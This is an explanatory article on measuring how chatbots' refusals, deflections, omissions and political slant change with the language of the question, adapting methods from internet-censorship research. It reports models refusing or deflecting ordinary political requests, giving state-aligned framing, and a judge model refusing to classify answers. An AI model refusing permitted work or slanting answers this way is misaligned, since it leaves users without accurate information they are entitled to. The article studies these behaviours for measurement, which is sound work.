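# Measuring how language models' refusals and political answers change with the language of the question

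## What it means for an answer to depend on the language of the question

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text of its own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek run on these models, and people ask them about elections, wars and governments in dozens of languages. The same question may get a full reply in one language and a refusal, a less detailed reply or a more flattering one in another. Since about 2023, computer scientists and political scientists have been studying how to measure these differences and what causes them.

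Suppose someone asks a chatbot in English why people protested in Minsk in 2020 and how the police responded. The chatbot describes the disputed presidential election in Belarus, the marches and the mass arrests. When someone else asks the same question in Russian, it replies that the events were complex, that opinions differ, and that official sources have more information. This example is invented, but it shows the kind of difference researchers look for. The *query language* is the language the user writes in. A *language gap* is the difference in some outcome, such as the refusal rate, between two query languages when the prompts (the texts that users send) match in content.

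Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (*Clash of Languages*, 2026) had 11 models from five countries write roughly 74,000 passages on 14 social and political topics in 16 languages. They then measured where each model's supposedly neutral passages fell between its own arguments for and against. The query language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in these positions as the choice of model did.

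### Refusal, deflection, omission and slant

A *refusal* openly declines the request, whether in the model's own words, a canned reply or an error message. A *deflection* withholds the help without openly declining. The Russian reply about Minsk is a deflection because it talks about the difficulty of the topic and answers neither part of the question. An *omission* responds to the question but leaves out central facts, as an account of Minsk would if it covered the election but not the arrests. *Slant* is how favourably an answer presents a government, leader or institution. An answer can include all the central facts and still be slanted, for example by describing the arrests as a return to order.

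*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate decisions to tell a refusal from a deflection. Coders first decide whether a response delivers what the user asked for in full, in part or not at all. They disregard what the model says it will do, because models sometimes declare a refusal and then comply, or the reverse. If the response delivers nothing, the coders then decide whether a phrase directly negates the requested act or the reader has to infer the refusal. Research on evasive politicians makes finer distinctions. *PolERo* (2026), a study of political evasion in Romanian, adopts a scheme in which a speaker who ignores the question is dodging, and one who moves to a different point is deflecting. The difference matters little to a user who wanted an answer, and deflection in the broad sense covers both.

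Many studies of language models distinguish "hard" from "soft" censorship or moderation, but they draw the boundary in different places. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from late 2024 about political figures. They count explicit refusals, entirely off-topic replies and placeholders as hard censorship. Soft censorship means leaving out or playing down notable elements. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, limit hard moderation to a complete refusal to engage. Their soft moderation includes evasive replies, heavy disclaimers, missing information, falsehoods and changes of subject. It even includes a reply in which Google's Gemini strongly disagreed with a hateful statement about gay people.

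The evasive answer about Minsk could therefore be classed as hard under one scheme and soft under the other. Noels and colleagues report a similar real case, in which YandexGPT, a Russian model, responded to a prompt about Hunter Biden by saying that many websites have information on the topic and offering a link. They class this as a refusal. Comparing "soft" rates from different studies therefore requires reading each study's definition first.

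Omission is harder to measure than refusal because someone has to decide what a proper answer would contain. When at least 80% of the models credit a politician with something or accuse them of it, Noels and colleagues expect the rest to mention it too. This method needs no list of correct answers, but it can't identify omissions where the models disagree. The models reached this level of agreement about a crime for only 9 of 57 figures born in China, compared with 102 of 408 born elsewhere in Asia. Noels and colleagues acknowledge that, because most of the models are Western, the method may exaggerate omissions by non-Western models.

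False answers don't fit neatly into any of the four outcomes. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) report that a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. They treat completely inaccurate answers as a sign of censorship, but acknowledge that a model may simply fabricate an answer when it has little information about a subject. Noels and colleagues set such answers aside because they think a developer is unlikely to steer a model towards them on purpose. It is more cautious to record false answers separately and leave their cause open.

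Sorting answers this way matters because the outcomes do not change together. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 English prompts on which R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, withheld a real answer. R1 gave a template-like statement favourable to China in 97.3% of these cases and openly refused in the other 2.7%, so a count of refusals would have missed nearly all of them. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) covers nine models that read images as well as text. Prompts in Chinese raised the share of answers with state-aligned framing for every model, by 3.2 to 26.3 percentage points, but the overall refusal rate was slightly lower in Chinese.

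### Five variables that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks about Russia in Russian is more likely than other users to be in Russia and to be using a Russian product. In ordinary use, several things change along with the language, so a test has to separate their effects. For the Minsk question, each row of the table varies one thing and keeps the rest fixed.

| What varies | Example of a comparison | A question it leaves open |
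|---|---|---|
| Query language | The question in English and in Russian | Does a Russian speaker in Moscow get the same answer as one in Berlin? |
| Answer language | The question in English, with an instruction to reply in English or in Russian | Does a question written in Russian change the answer? |
| Subject country (the country the question is about) | A question in English about a protest in Minsk and about a similar one in Paris | Does the answer about Minsk change in Russian? |
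| User location | The question in Russian from Moscow and from Berlin | Does the question in English get a fuller answer in either city? |
| Developer's home country | The question in Russian to a Russian model and to an American one | Does either model answer more fully in English? |

The language of the question and the language of the answer are the hardest pair to separate. A chatbot normally replies in the language of the question, so an ordinary comparison changes both at once. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) asked questions in English and told the model to reply in either the Simplified characters of mainland China or the Traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong. The differences between answers in the two scripts shrank in most models but did not disappear. The researchers conclude that the languages of the prompt and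 the response probably both play a part.

The same authors also write that users' "language, not location" predicts how closely an answer resembles text subject to China's censorship. Their experiment supports the claim about language, but the claim about location is an inference because they did not compare locations. Lipphardt and colleagues sent queries through servers in 12 countries and found differences between them. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated German political statements at a rate about 74% higher, in relative terms, when the query came from India than when it came from Brazil. However, they did not repeat each query several times, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

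A chatbot's answer can change with the country it is asked about, even when the language stays the same. The WCBI news story *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (July 2026) relays an Associated Press example in which Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic, would write a pamphlet critical of Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. A user who made all five requests in English would see this difference, but it would not show whether Claude's answers depend on the language of the question.

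The developer's home country combines several causes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point out that Chinese and American models differ in regulation, training data, design and the developers' choices about safety. Pan and Xu compared both developers and languages. All their models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much wider than the gap between languages. Amayuelas and colleagues appear to have found the opposite, but neither ranking of causes holds for every outcome. Pan and Xu counted refusals on Chinese politics, while Amayuelas and colleagues scored the stance of passages the models wrote on topics such as immigration and climate change.

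### Where an answer takes shape

A user sees one reply on a screen, but several parts of the system may have had a hand in it.

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, most of it from the web. What people have written in a language depends partly on what they could publish in it. Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages that developers often train models on, for 326 sites known to follow Chinese information controls, and found pages from 325 of them. This shows that such text is available to models, but not how much it influences any particular model.

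Post-training then teaches the model how to respond, including what to refuse, often by rewarding the replies that human raters prefer. If this training covers one language more thoroughly than another, the model may refuse different requests in each. Whatever a model learns in pretraining or post-training is stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so every copy includes it. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 was still evasive in copies that people run on their own machines, so DeepSeek's website cannot be the only source of the evasions.

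*Input and output filters.* A company can also run separate programs that check the question before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user, and return an error or a stock message instead. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, call this active moderation, as opposed to passive moderation, which works by retraining the model. Their example is a layer that Microsoft appears to have added to its Copilot chatbot in May 2024 to block questions about elections. Liu and colleagues note that a filter affects only the company's own service, while a restriction in the weights remains in every copy of the model. Noels and colleagues treat identical wording in reply to different questions as the sign of a filter, and freshly composed refusals as the sign of training. This rule of thumb is useful but fails for R1, which gives formulaic replies even in private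 copies that run outside DeepSeek's own filters.

The user interface, meaning the website or app, can also affect the answer. Researchers often bypass it by using the API, through which other programs call a model. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) put sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the web versions and the API, and found the web versions consistently more restrictive. The interface sometimes removes text that the model has already produced. For *The answers that disappear* (2026), AIthropology Lab asked nine models in Spanish and Chinese about feminism in China, and twice saw text appear on the screen and then disappear. Anyone who saved only the final screen would have recorded no answer, even though the system had begun one.

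### The dispute over the word "censorship"

Pan and Xu reserve the word "censorship" for restrictions that a government compels companies to carry out. China imposes such restrictions. Its 2023 Interim Measures require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Services able to mobilise the public must also pass a security assessment before release.

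Other authors use "censorship" more broadly. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, apply it to refusals that suppress politically sensitive content, whoever is responsible for them. Ahmed and colleagues use "censorship bias" for cases where a model has picked up the omissions in censored text without anyone intending it. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Chinese censorship is leaking into answers from American AI* (2026) also uses the word for something unintended, which the article says American chatbots do "unwittingly". Naseh and colleagues use the term most broadly. Their "global censorship" includes practically every model's refusal to explain how to make explosives, while their "local censorship" is behaviour peculiar to one model that reflects its owner's policies.

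The narrow definition is useful because it identifies who is responsible, but outsiders can seldom prove that responsibility. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not establish a causal link between Chinese regulation and the refusals they counted. Noels and colleagues first define censorship as deliberate, then drop that requirement in a footnote because they often cannot assess intent. Ahmed and colleagues defend the broad usage, arguing that for users the cause is secondary to the fact that the answers differ. That is fair for users, but anyone who wants to fix the problem needs to know the cause, since unbalanced training text and a legal order call for different remedies. The terms refusal, deflection, omission and slant have the advantage of describing an answer without implying why the model gave it.

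A language gap is not enough to show intent or state pressure. Lipphardt and colleagues found soft moderation in 24.9% of cases for Zulu and 14.3% for German. They tested Zulu as a language of South Africa, which the internet freedom index they used rates as free, and they can only speculate whether incomplete training data or deliberate bias caused the difference. Finding out which of the two answers is faulty requires checking both against the facts.

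A model can give the same answer in two languages and still be inaccurate. When asked in English about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. If it gives the same reply in Chinese, the language gap is zero and readers of both languages get the Chinese government's position. Agreement between models doesn't show that they are accurate either. When Amayuelas and colleagues checked whether models argued both sides of an issue equally well, they graded 14.5% of the pairs as lopsided. Most of these concerned gender, immigration and climate change, and all 11 models leaned the same way on those topics.

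## How internet censorship is measured, and what carries over to language models

Researchers who measure internet censorship have spent more than two decades on a problem much like the language gap. When a web page fails to load in one country, the government may have ordered internet providers to block it. But the site may also be down, the connection may be poor, or the site's owner may turn away visitors from that country. The methods for telling these causes apart are a good starting point for testing language models, though some rely on things a chatbot doesn't have.

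### How a test detects a blocked website

The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) makes free software that volunteers run on their own phones and computers. Its most widely used test, Web Connectivity, goes through the steps by which a browser loads a page:

1. It looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), which works like an address book for the internet.
2. It connects to that address.
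3. If the site uses encryption, it sets up an encrypted connection.
4. It requests the page.

A control server on an uncensored network goes through the same steps, and the software compares the results. The step where they diverge suggests how the site is blocked. In March 2023, for example, an Iranian provider answered a DNS request for Instagram with a private address that hosts Iran's *block page*, a notice that the site is off limits. In Pakistan a month earlier, the address for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle was correct and the connection opened, but it broke off as soon as the encrypted set-up began. Under OONI's *Web Connectivity*, a page that does arrive counts as different from the control copy if the status codes differ, or if the length, the header names and the title all differ.

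A mismatch can have causes other than censorship, since servers fail and many sites show different pages to visitors from different countries. OONI labels a result "confirmed" only when its software finds a known block page or an address that censors are known to use. It labels every other mismatch an "anomaly", a category that contains most real blocking along with many false alarms. OONI therefore advises researchers to look at many results from the same network over time, because the same failure on every attempt is much stronger evidence than a single failure. It sets no minimum number of measurements because the number needed depends on the sites and networks.

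In *ICLab*, Niaki, Cho and colleagues (2019) describe stricter rules for excluding outages. Their platform, also called ICLab, made 53.9 million measurements of web pages in 62 countries between January 2017 and September 2018, running each test list at least once every three days. If the control computer also fails to connect, with the same error, they conclude that the site is down for everyone. If the errors differ, they leave the case undecided. They also discard any irregularity in the data traffic that they have seen only once for a given page in a given country. Under these rules, the researchers could firmly attribute to censorship only 0.7% of the 19.5 million apparent cases of someone inserting data into a connection.

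Researchers can also test for censorship without volunteers. *Censored Planet* (Sundara Raman, Shenoy and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform that uses servers that already exist in each country. Some are echo servers, which return any message they receive. The researchers send a message containing the name of a sensitive website, with control messages before and after it. If the server returns the control messages but repeatedly fails to return the sensitive one, something along the route is reacting to the name. In another technique, the researchers request made-up domain names from a web server to learn how it normally replies when it can't fulfil a request, then request a real site that a censor might block. The platform collected 21.8 billion data points in its first 20 months. Each week it tests 2,000 domains and addresses from more than 95,000 *vantage points*, the network locations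 from which a test runs, in 221 countries and territories.

### Choosing what to test

No one can test the whole web, so researchers test lists of sites. For ICLab, Niaki and colleagues combined the world's 500 most visited sites with lists of sensitive sites compiled by activists and researchers, some global and some specific to one country. What a government appeared to censor depended on the list. Of the sites ICLab found blocked in Saudi Arabia, 70% of those on the popular list were pornographic, while 54% of those on the list made for Saudi Arabia were news outlets.

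Lists also go out of date. More than half the sites on a country's list may no longer exist, but testing them can still reveal blocking because censors are slow to update their own lists. In March 2023 OONI found an Indian network still blocking paktimes.com, a defunct site whose domain was for sale.

Testing items already thought to be sensitive helps researchers find censorship, but it is a poor way to estimate how common censorship is. *Missing Links* (2023), by the Toronto research group Citizen Lab, used two lists to test eight search platforms accessible in China, including Baidu, Weibo and Microsoft's Bing. The first list contained the names of 18,863 notable people, chosen by how often their Wikipedia articles were viewed and how often people searched for them. At least one platform restricted 1,054 of the names, or about one in 18. The second list contained 505,903 keywords from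 other Chinese censorship lists. It led the researchers to 60,774 distinct combinations of words that trigger filtering, but they can't use it to estimate what share of ordinary searches the filters affect.

The same distinction applies to sets of prompts. Naseh and colleagues collected roughly 10,000 prompts because R1 withheld an answer to them. The set is useful for studying how R1 withholds answers, but a rate calculated from it would greatly overstate how often R1 does so on political questions in general.

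### Recognising a block page

Block pages differ between countries and change over time, so keeping a complete collection is laborious. In 2014 Jones, Lee and colleagues, in *Automated Detection and Fingerprinting of Censorship Block Pages*, proposed a shortcut: a block page is usually much shorter than the page it replaces. They measured the difference as

|length of control page − length of test page| ÷ length of the longer page

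If the control copy is 50 kilobytes and the test copy is 5, the difference is 90%. They tried this on more than 500,000 pairs of pages, each pairing a test copy from one of 49 countries with a control copy that colleagues had fetched in Toronto at about the same time. Flagging every difference above about 30% caught 95% of the block pages and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the accessible pages.

Because accessible pages outnumbered block pages by about 17 to one, even that low error rate meant that roughly one in five of the flagged pages was a false alarm. OONI adopted the threshold in a code change, Filastò's *Make the blocking detection heuristics more strict* (2016), which credits the 2014 paper. Niaki and colleagues examined 12,506 anomalous pages that OONI's volunteers had reported in August and September 2018, and their own detector classed only 3,201 as censorship. By their detector's standard,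 74.4% were false alarms, most often because the server had returned an empty page. *Measuring the Deployment of Network Censorship* (2020), which reports filters in more than 100 countries, also criticises the length method for its many false positives.

The same problem arises when chatbot answers are classified automatically. If a model rarely refuses in some language, most of the answers labelled as refusals may be ordinary answers, even if the classifier's error rate is low. A measured difference in refusal rates between languages could then come from the classifier's mistakes rather than the model's behaviour.

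Filtering products make block pages by filling in a template and changing only a few words, so Jones and colleagues grouped pages by counting the formatting tags in their code. This method scored 0.98 out of 1 for reproducing the known templates, compared with 0.64 for grouping by page length. ICLab relies on 308 hand-checked text patterns and uses software to suggest groups of similar pages for people to inspect. Inspecting these groups uncovered 48 previously unknown block pages in 13 countries. Some of the patterns at first also matched news articles that quoted a block page. Similarly, a search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" can mistake a chatbot's full answer for a refusal if the answer quotes one.

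Niaki and colleagues distinguish *overt* censorship, which shows a block page, from *covert* censorship, which looks like an ordinary network error. They cite earlier research in which Yemen openly blocked pornography, which is illegal there, but covertly blocked political content that was legal. Censors can also switch from overt to covert censorship. Citizen Lab recounts a 2014 study of Weibo that found explicit censorship notices for 693 of 2,429 sensitive keywords. Months later, most of these searches no longer produced a notice but still returned nothing. Similarly, a chatbot's refusal rate could fall because it has begun to answer or because it now deflects.

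### Where the test runs from

Researchers can test internet censorship from abroad with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server somewhere else, but VPN companies don't always put their servers where they advertise them. Niaki and colleagues checked server locations by timing signals between each server and computers in known places. They rejected a server if a signal would have had to travel faster than 153 kilometres per millisecond to reach the advertised country and return in time. The companies they used advertised servers in 216 countries, and the check confirmed the location in only 55. The check was deliberately strict, so some of the rejected servers may have been where the companies said. Server locations are also uncertain in any chatbot study that relies on remote servers, such as the audit from 12 countries by Lipphardt and colleagues, unless the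 researchers verify them.

Even a server in the right country may not have a typical connection. Commercial VPN servers usually sit in data centres, where providers may filter less than they do on home connections. A network can also be unusually strict. The blocking rate ICLab measured in Kenya jumped from about 0.4% to 10% in March 2017 because a volunteer's device spent that month on a network with its own commercial filter. In an Australian example from OONI, the BBC's website appeared to be blocked because the volunteer's computer was using a Russian DNS server.

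### The people and servers that researchers rely on

Censorship tests request forbidden material, and the requests may be traced to someone living under the government that forbids it. Niaki and colleagues warn that volunteers could face legal or extralegal punishment, especially if they already work in human rights. The team obtains informed consent, stays in touch with volunteers and follows the political situation in their countries. It judged Iran and Syria too dangerous to recruit in. It prefers to use commercial VPN companies, which can assess the risks of operating in a country, and avoids services that send traffic through ordinary people's home connections. This caution leaves coverage thinnest where censorship is likely to be heaviest, with only eight of the 62 countries in their ICLab data counted as "not free".

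Sundara Raman and colleagues reduce the risk to individuals by using routers and servers that are part of the internet's infrastructure. Authorities who traced a request to one of these machines could see that nobody had been browsing the web on it. The machines' operators have not agreed to take part, so the team limits the burden on them by restricting the rate of its requests and providing a web page that explains the project and lets operators opt out. Over 20 months, the team received about one complaint a month, and none reported technical or legal harm. University ethics boards typically consider such work outside their remit when it involves no human subjects or personal data, so researchers have had to develop their own norms.

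Testing a chatbot is often safer than testing web censorship, since a researcher can send questions in Persian or Uyghur from an office in Toronto. The risk remains when a study needs local accounts or connections. If a volunteer asks a chatbot about a banned protest, the company receives the question as readable text, possibly linked to a name or phone number, which may be more incriminating than a failed request for a web page. Researchers can avoid exposing volunteers by renting a server in the country, but they may not see what a registered local user would see.

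### Telling a company's choice from a government's order

Some website operators themselves deliberately deny access to visitors from particular countries, a practice called *geoblocking*. In *403 Forbidden*, McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) tested for it on the 10,000 most popular websites, and then on a sample from the top million, using thousands of vantage points in 177 countries. To distinguish geoblocking from state censorship and automatic defences against abuse, they focused on large hosting and delivery companies that offer geoblocking as a feature. They checked their results against data from one of these companies, Cloudflare, and found them accurate.

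Websites turned away visitors from Iran, Syria, Sudan, Cuba and Russia at the highest rates. Finance and banking sites were especially likely to do this, probably because of American economic sanctions, according to McDonald and colleagues. The Conversation's *The web really isn't worldwide* gives more ordinary reasons as well. A shop may not deliver to a country, or a company may find it easier to exclude everyone there than to improve its security.

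Someone who saw only the failed page in Tehran might blame the Iranian government for a decision made in the United States. But a company that blocks a page may also be acting under state pressure. ICLab found six cases in which the blog host WordPress.com appeared to be withholding political and religious blogs at the request of Turkey or Russia.

The reasons for a chatbot's refusal can be similarly hard to tell apart. The developer may avoid questions about elections in any country to protect its reputation, or it may be following one country's law. A general company rule is a likely explanation if the chatbot refuses comparable questions about every country, but less likely if it refuses them for only one. In that case, company policies, laws and internal documents may show whether a government asked for the refusal.

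Geoblocking can also make a control location less useful by preventing it from reaching the material. When Citizen Lab tried from Toronto to open the Chinese websites in its study, about one in six failed to load properly, and some of these displayed notices that they did not accept foreign visitors.

### Finding the words that trigger a filter

A search engine that returns nothing may be filtering the query, or there may be nothing to find. Citizen Lab distinguishes the two with queries it calls *truisms*, which are practically certain to return results unless they are filtered. On Bing, for instance, the researchers searched for pages containing either the word "microsoft" or a sensitive name. Pages containing "microsoft" exist, so an empty result means the name triggered the filter.

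They also used truisms to detect what they call soft censorship, in which a search returns results only from approved sources such as Chinese state media. (Studies of language models define "soft" more broadly.) To test for it, they limited the search to microsoft.com, a site unlikely to be on the approved list. If the query then returned nothing, the search was restricted to approved sources. Of the 1,054 restricted names, 449 were subject only to soft censorship.

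To find the exact words responsible, the researchers use an algorithm that repeatedly shortens the text:

1. Remove the second half of a blocked text and search again.
2. If the filter still reacts, remove more. If it doesn't, put some of the text back.
3. Continue until the last character of the trigger is clear, then find the first character in the same way.
4. If the resulting word does not set off the filter alone, search the remaining text for the other words in the combination.

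They repeat the whole procedure twice more over about three hours before accepting a result, because the platforms sometimes behave inconsistently. After many automated queries, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, stopped returning results for any search, even harmless ones. A chatbot service that limits heavy users could produce a similar run of errors, which a careless researcher might count as refusals.

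Knowing the exact trigger prevents mistaken explanations. In 2022, a journalist noticed that Weibo restricted searches for "potato". The filter was reacting to the first three letters, "pot", because of the drug. The restriction looked political because it was noticed after a tense exchange between Xi Jinping and the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau, whose Chinese nickname means "little potato". How much each rule covers also matters. Citizen Lab found 559 soft-censorship rules on Baidu containing the character for Xi's surname and only one on Bing, but Bing's rule restricted more searches than all of Baidu's combined because it covered every query with that character.

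Citizen Lab suggests that truisms could also reveal restrictions on chatbots. Its example comes from the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who asked an early version of ChatGPT what religion the first Jewish president of the United States would be. The chatbot replied that this was impossible to predict. A lack of information can't explain the failure, because the question contains its own answer. The failure could be a reasoning error rather than a restriction, so a tester should also try the same form of question on a neutral subject.

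The shortening algorithm transfers less easily to language models. When Citizen Lab used it on Bing's filter for sexual content, which seems to use machine learning and not a word list, it returned mostly meaningless strings, one of which included the word "you" four times. A language model's own refusals don't come from a word list either, and cutting a prompt in half usually changes the request. The algorithm is still useful for testing a separate keyword filter in front of the model. For testing the model itself, it is better to keep the sentence whole and change one feature at a time, much as Ahmed and colleagues did when they varied only the script of the reply.

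### The counterparts in a test of a language model

The table pairs each network method with its nearest equivalent for language models. The *control set* contains prompts that are not politically sensitive, such as requests for a recipe or an explanation of photosynthesis.

| Testing a network | Testing a language model | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Control location | Control language, often English | Whether the response differs from the one users get elsewhere |
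| Test list of websites | Prompt set | Which subjects produce a difference |
| Made-up domain names | Control set | How the system behaves when nothing sensitive is involved |
| Block page | Stock refusal | Whether the system openly withholds something |
| Page length | Answer length | Which answers a person should check for omissions |
| Repeated fetch | Repeated sampling (sending the same prompt many times) | Whether one result was a fluke |
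| Vantage point with a verified location | Verified location, with a record of the account and interface | Whether the user's location matters |
| Check for geoblocking | Comparison with the company's rules and with answers about other countries | Whether the company may be applying a policy of its own |
| Keyword isolation | Changing one word, the script or the country named | What sets off the change in the answer |

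### Where the analogy fails

The most serious difference is that a chatbot's answer has no uncensored original to compare it with. The copy of a web page fetched in Toronto is a good approximation of what someone in a censored country would otherwise have read, but a model writes each answer afresh. English often serves as the control language because models tend to have more English training text, but an English answer can be slanted too, as R1's reply about Taiwan was. The comparison therefore needs an outside standard, such as a list of facts that any adequate answer should contain.

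Chance also plays a different role. An internet provider usually either blocks a site or doesn't, and repeated tests help researchers rule out temporary faults. A chatbot normally chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a question three times in ten while working as its developer intended. Repeating the question lets researchers estimate how often the model refuses. Suppose a model refuses a question half the time in both English and Russian. A researcher who asks once in each language has a 50% chance of getting a refusal in one and an answer in the other, even though the refusal rates are the same. ICLab's practice of discarding irregularities seen only once would be a mistake here, because even one refusal in 20 attempts counts toward the refusal rate.

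Websites and blocklists change over time, but network researchers can save what they observe and compare copies from the same day. Niaki and colleagues keep complete records of the data traffic so that they can apply new methods to old measurements. Citizen Lab (2023) was already monitoring search censorship when the former Chinese premier Li Keqiang died in 2023, so it could track how censorship changed on seven platforms. A company can also replace the model behind a chatbot, or alter its filters, without telling anyone. If a researcher asks all the English questions in March and all the Russian ones in April, an update in between may look like a difference between the languages. It is safer to alternate between the languages and to save every full answer with its date and model version. Researchers can reclassify saved answers later, but they can't ask new questions once a company withdraws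 a model that only it can run.

Finally, translating a prompt changes the text being tested, whereas a censorship test can request the same web address in Toronto and Tehran. Chinese usually takes far fewer characters than English to convey the same content, so a 30% length threshold would flag many complete answers. Comparing each political answer with neutral answers in the same language reduces this problem, but it doesn't help when the translation itself carries a political meaning. For example, a Russian translator must choose between the prepositions *v* and *na* for "in Ukraine", and many readers take the choice as a sign of whether the writer accepts Ukraine as an independent country.

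## Matching prompts and classifying answers across languages

Political questions contain many wording choices like the one between *v* and *na*, so researchers need to identify the ones that matter before testing. They also need a way to classify answers that works equally well in every language. A mistake at either stage can create a false difference between languages or hide a real one.

### Making the questions equivalent

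Researchers often write their prompts in English and translate them by machine. They commonly check the results with *back-translation*, translating the text back into English and comparing it with the original. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) used this check on 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a human right, translated into seven languages. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the averages ranged from 0.955 for Spanish to 0.812 for Zulu. A high average can still include poor matches. Russian averaged 0.922, but one Russian scenario scored only 0.144.

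Back-translation also misses mistranslations that turn back into the original English. One scenario describes a hurricane that has left much of a country "without power", meaning electricity. The Chinese version uses 没有权力, which means "without authority" but can become "without power" again when translated back. A Chinese reader could take the phrase to mean that the government has lost control, which might make the surveillance it then imposes seem more reasonable. The models in this study endorsed restrictions more readily in Chinese than in English. One faulty phrase can't explain a pattern across 144 scenarios, but a native speaker should read every prompt to catch such errors.

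Even a defensible translation can change a question's political framing. Pan and Xu point out that a prompt could describe Ai Weiwei, who is known both for his art and for criticising the Chinese government, as an "artist" or as a "pro-democracy activist". Suppose the English prompt asks why Chinese police detained the artist Ai Weiwei in 2011, but the Chinese prompt calls him a pro-democracy activist. If the model refuses only in Chinese, the cause may be the description rather than the language. Researchers can check by testing both descriptions in both languages, using four prompts in total. The same approach works for places with rival names.

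Native speakers notice other problems. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI institutes jointly tested two older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The software that translated the prompts into Cantonese kept confusing it with Mandarin, so a native speaker had to edit the translations heavily. The Farsi prompts used formal language, although people may write to chatbots informally. Translators had instructions to leave personal names unchanged, which can put left-to-right English names into right-to-left Farsi sentences.

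Even a perfectly translated prompt may amount to a different request in another country. One prompt concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had already expired in Canada, whose law the Cantonese reviewer was applying. A request to mock a king raises the same difficulty if mocking him is legal in one country and a crime in another.

Native speakers can write the prompts from scratch in each language instead of translating them. These prompts sound more natural, but they don't match across languages, so different answers may reflect different questions. A compromise is to write half the prompts in each language, on similar topics, and translate each half into the other language. If answers differ between languages only for prompts first written in English, awkward translation is a likely cause.

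### Drawing topics from more than one country

The choice of topics can bias a comparison even if every translation is perfect. Pan and Xu took their 145 questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. These questions suit a study of Chinese censorship but would be a poor basis for ranking languages. Suppose a model avoids whatever is controversial in the country where a language is mainly spoken. It refuses questions about the Tiananmen protests in Chinese and questions about the war in Ukraine in Russian. Researchers who asked only about Chinese controversies would find extra refusals in Chinese but not in Russian, and might wrongly conclude that only Chinese speakers are affected.

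Yadav and colleagues tried to widen a collection of about 1,330 prompts on topics that are sensitive in China. They used a smaller version of DeepSeek's R1 to rewrite prompts for other countries, including France, Russia and Israel. However, a Chinese controversy moved to France may not be controversial there, and R1 is an awkward choice because it withholds answers about Chinese politics. The researchers also used posts that Twitter had removed, covering Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. These posts are a better guide to what is sensitive in each country.

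A safer design collects topics separately for each country and asks about all of them in every language. Fifty topics each from China, Russia, Turkey and the United States would give 200 questions in each of four languages. Researchers can then tell whether a model's answers in Russian are more guarded on all topics or only on those about Russia.

### Ways of classifying an answer

The simplest way to find refusals is to search for *refusal phrases*. Pan and Xu counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a Chinese expression such as "sorry", "I am unable" or "I do not know" and stayed within 100 characters. The results agreed with human and model labels more than 90% of the time. The length limit avoids counting a full answer that happens to contain an apology, but it also excludes long refusals. The same limit would be much stricter in English, which needs more characters to say the same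 thing, so Pan and Xu translated the English answers into Chinese to make the two languages comparable.

Phrase lists miss most deflections, which have no set wording. If a model refuses openly in English but deflects in Chinese, a phrase list will make it look more forthcoming in Chinese. Open refusals also vary. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models on requests such as writing flyers against governments. Models sometimes refused without explanation and sometimes cited the law, company policy or safety. Sometimes a model cited a general policy against criticising named leaders but applied it only to some leaders. The reason a model gives is worth recording, but not as evidence of the real cause.

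A *trained classifier* is a model that has learned from human-labelled examples how to sort answers. It can recognise a refusal that contains none of the usual phrases. It tends to misclassify kinds of answer that were rare in its examples, so a classifier trained mostly on English may miss indirect refusals in other languages.

A *judge model* is a general-purpose language model that classifies answers using written definitions of the categories, which makes finer distinctions easy to add. Yadav and colleagues used GPT-4o to separate complete refusals, partial refusals, direct answers and failures such as nonsense. To check it, they compared each of three judge models' verdicts with the majority verdict of the three. GPT-4o matched the majority on 97% of the answers from one model but only 86% of those from another, so a judge that works well on one model's answers may do worse on another's.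 This check can't detect mistakes that the judges share.

Judge models can miss refusals that don't follow the usual English pattern. The one that Vij and colleagues used detected refusals in Farsi only when they came at the start of the answer. They also report that models avoided direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, which they attribute to politeness norms. When the testers asked about creating malware, for example, one model's English answer stressed that this was unethical and described ethical software development instead. Its Farsi answer gave general information about developing software and did not address malware. A judge that checks only for refusals could easily count this deflection as an ordinary answer.

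A judge model may also refuse to classify an answer. Samway and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as their judge, but it refused more than half the time, so they switched to GPT-4.1. If a judge refuses more often in one language, the remaining answers may no longer be comparable across languages.

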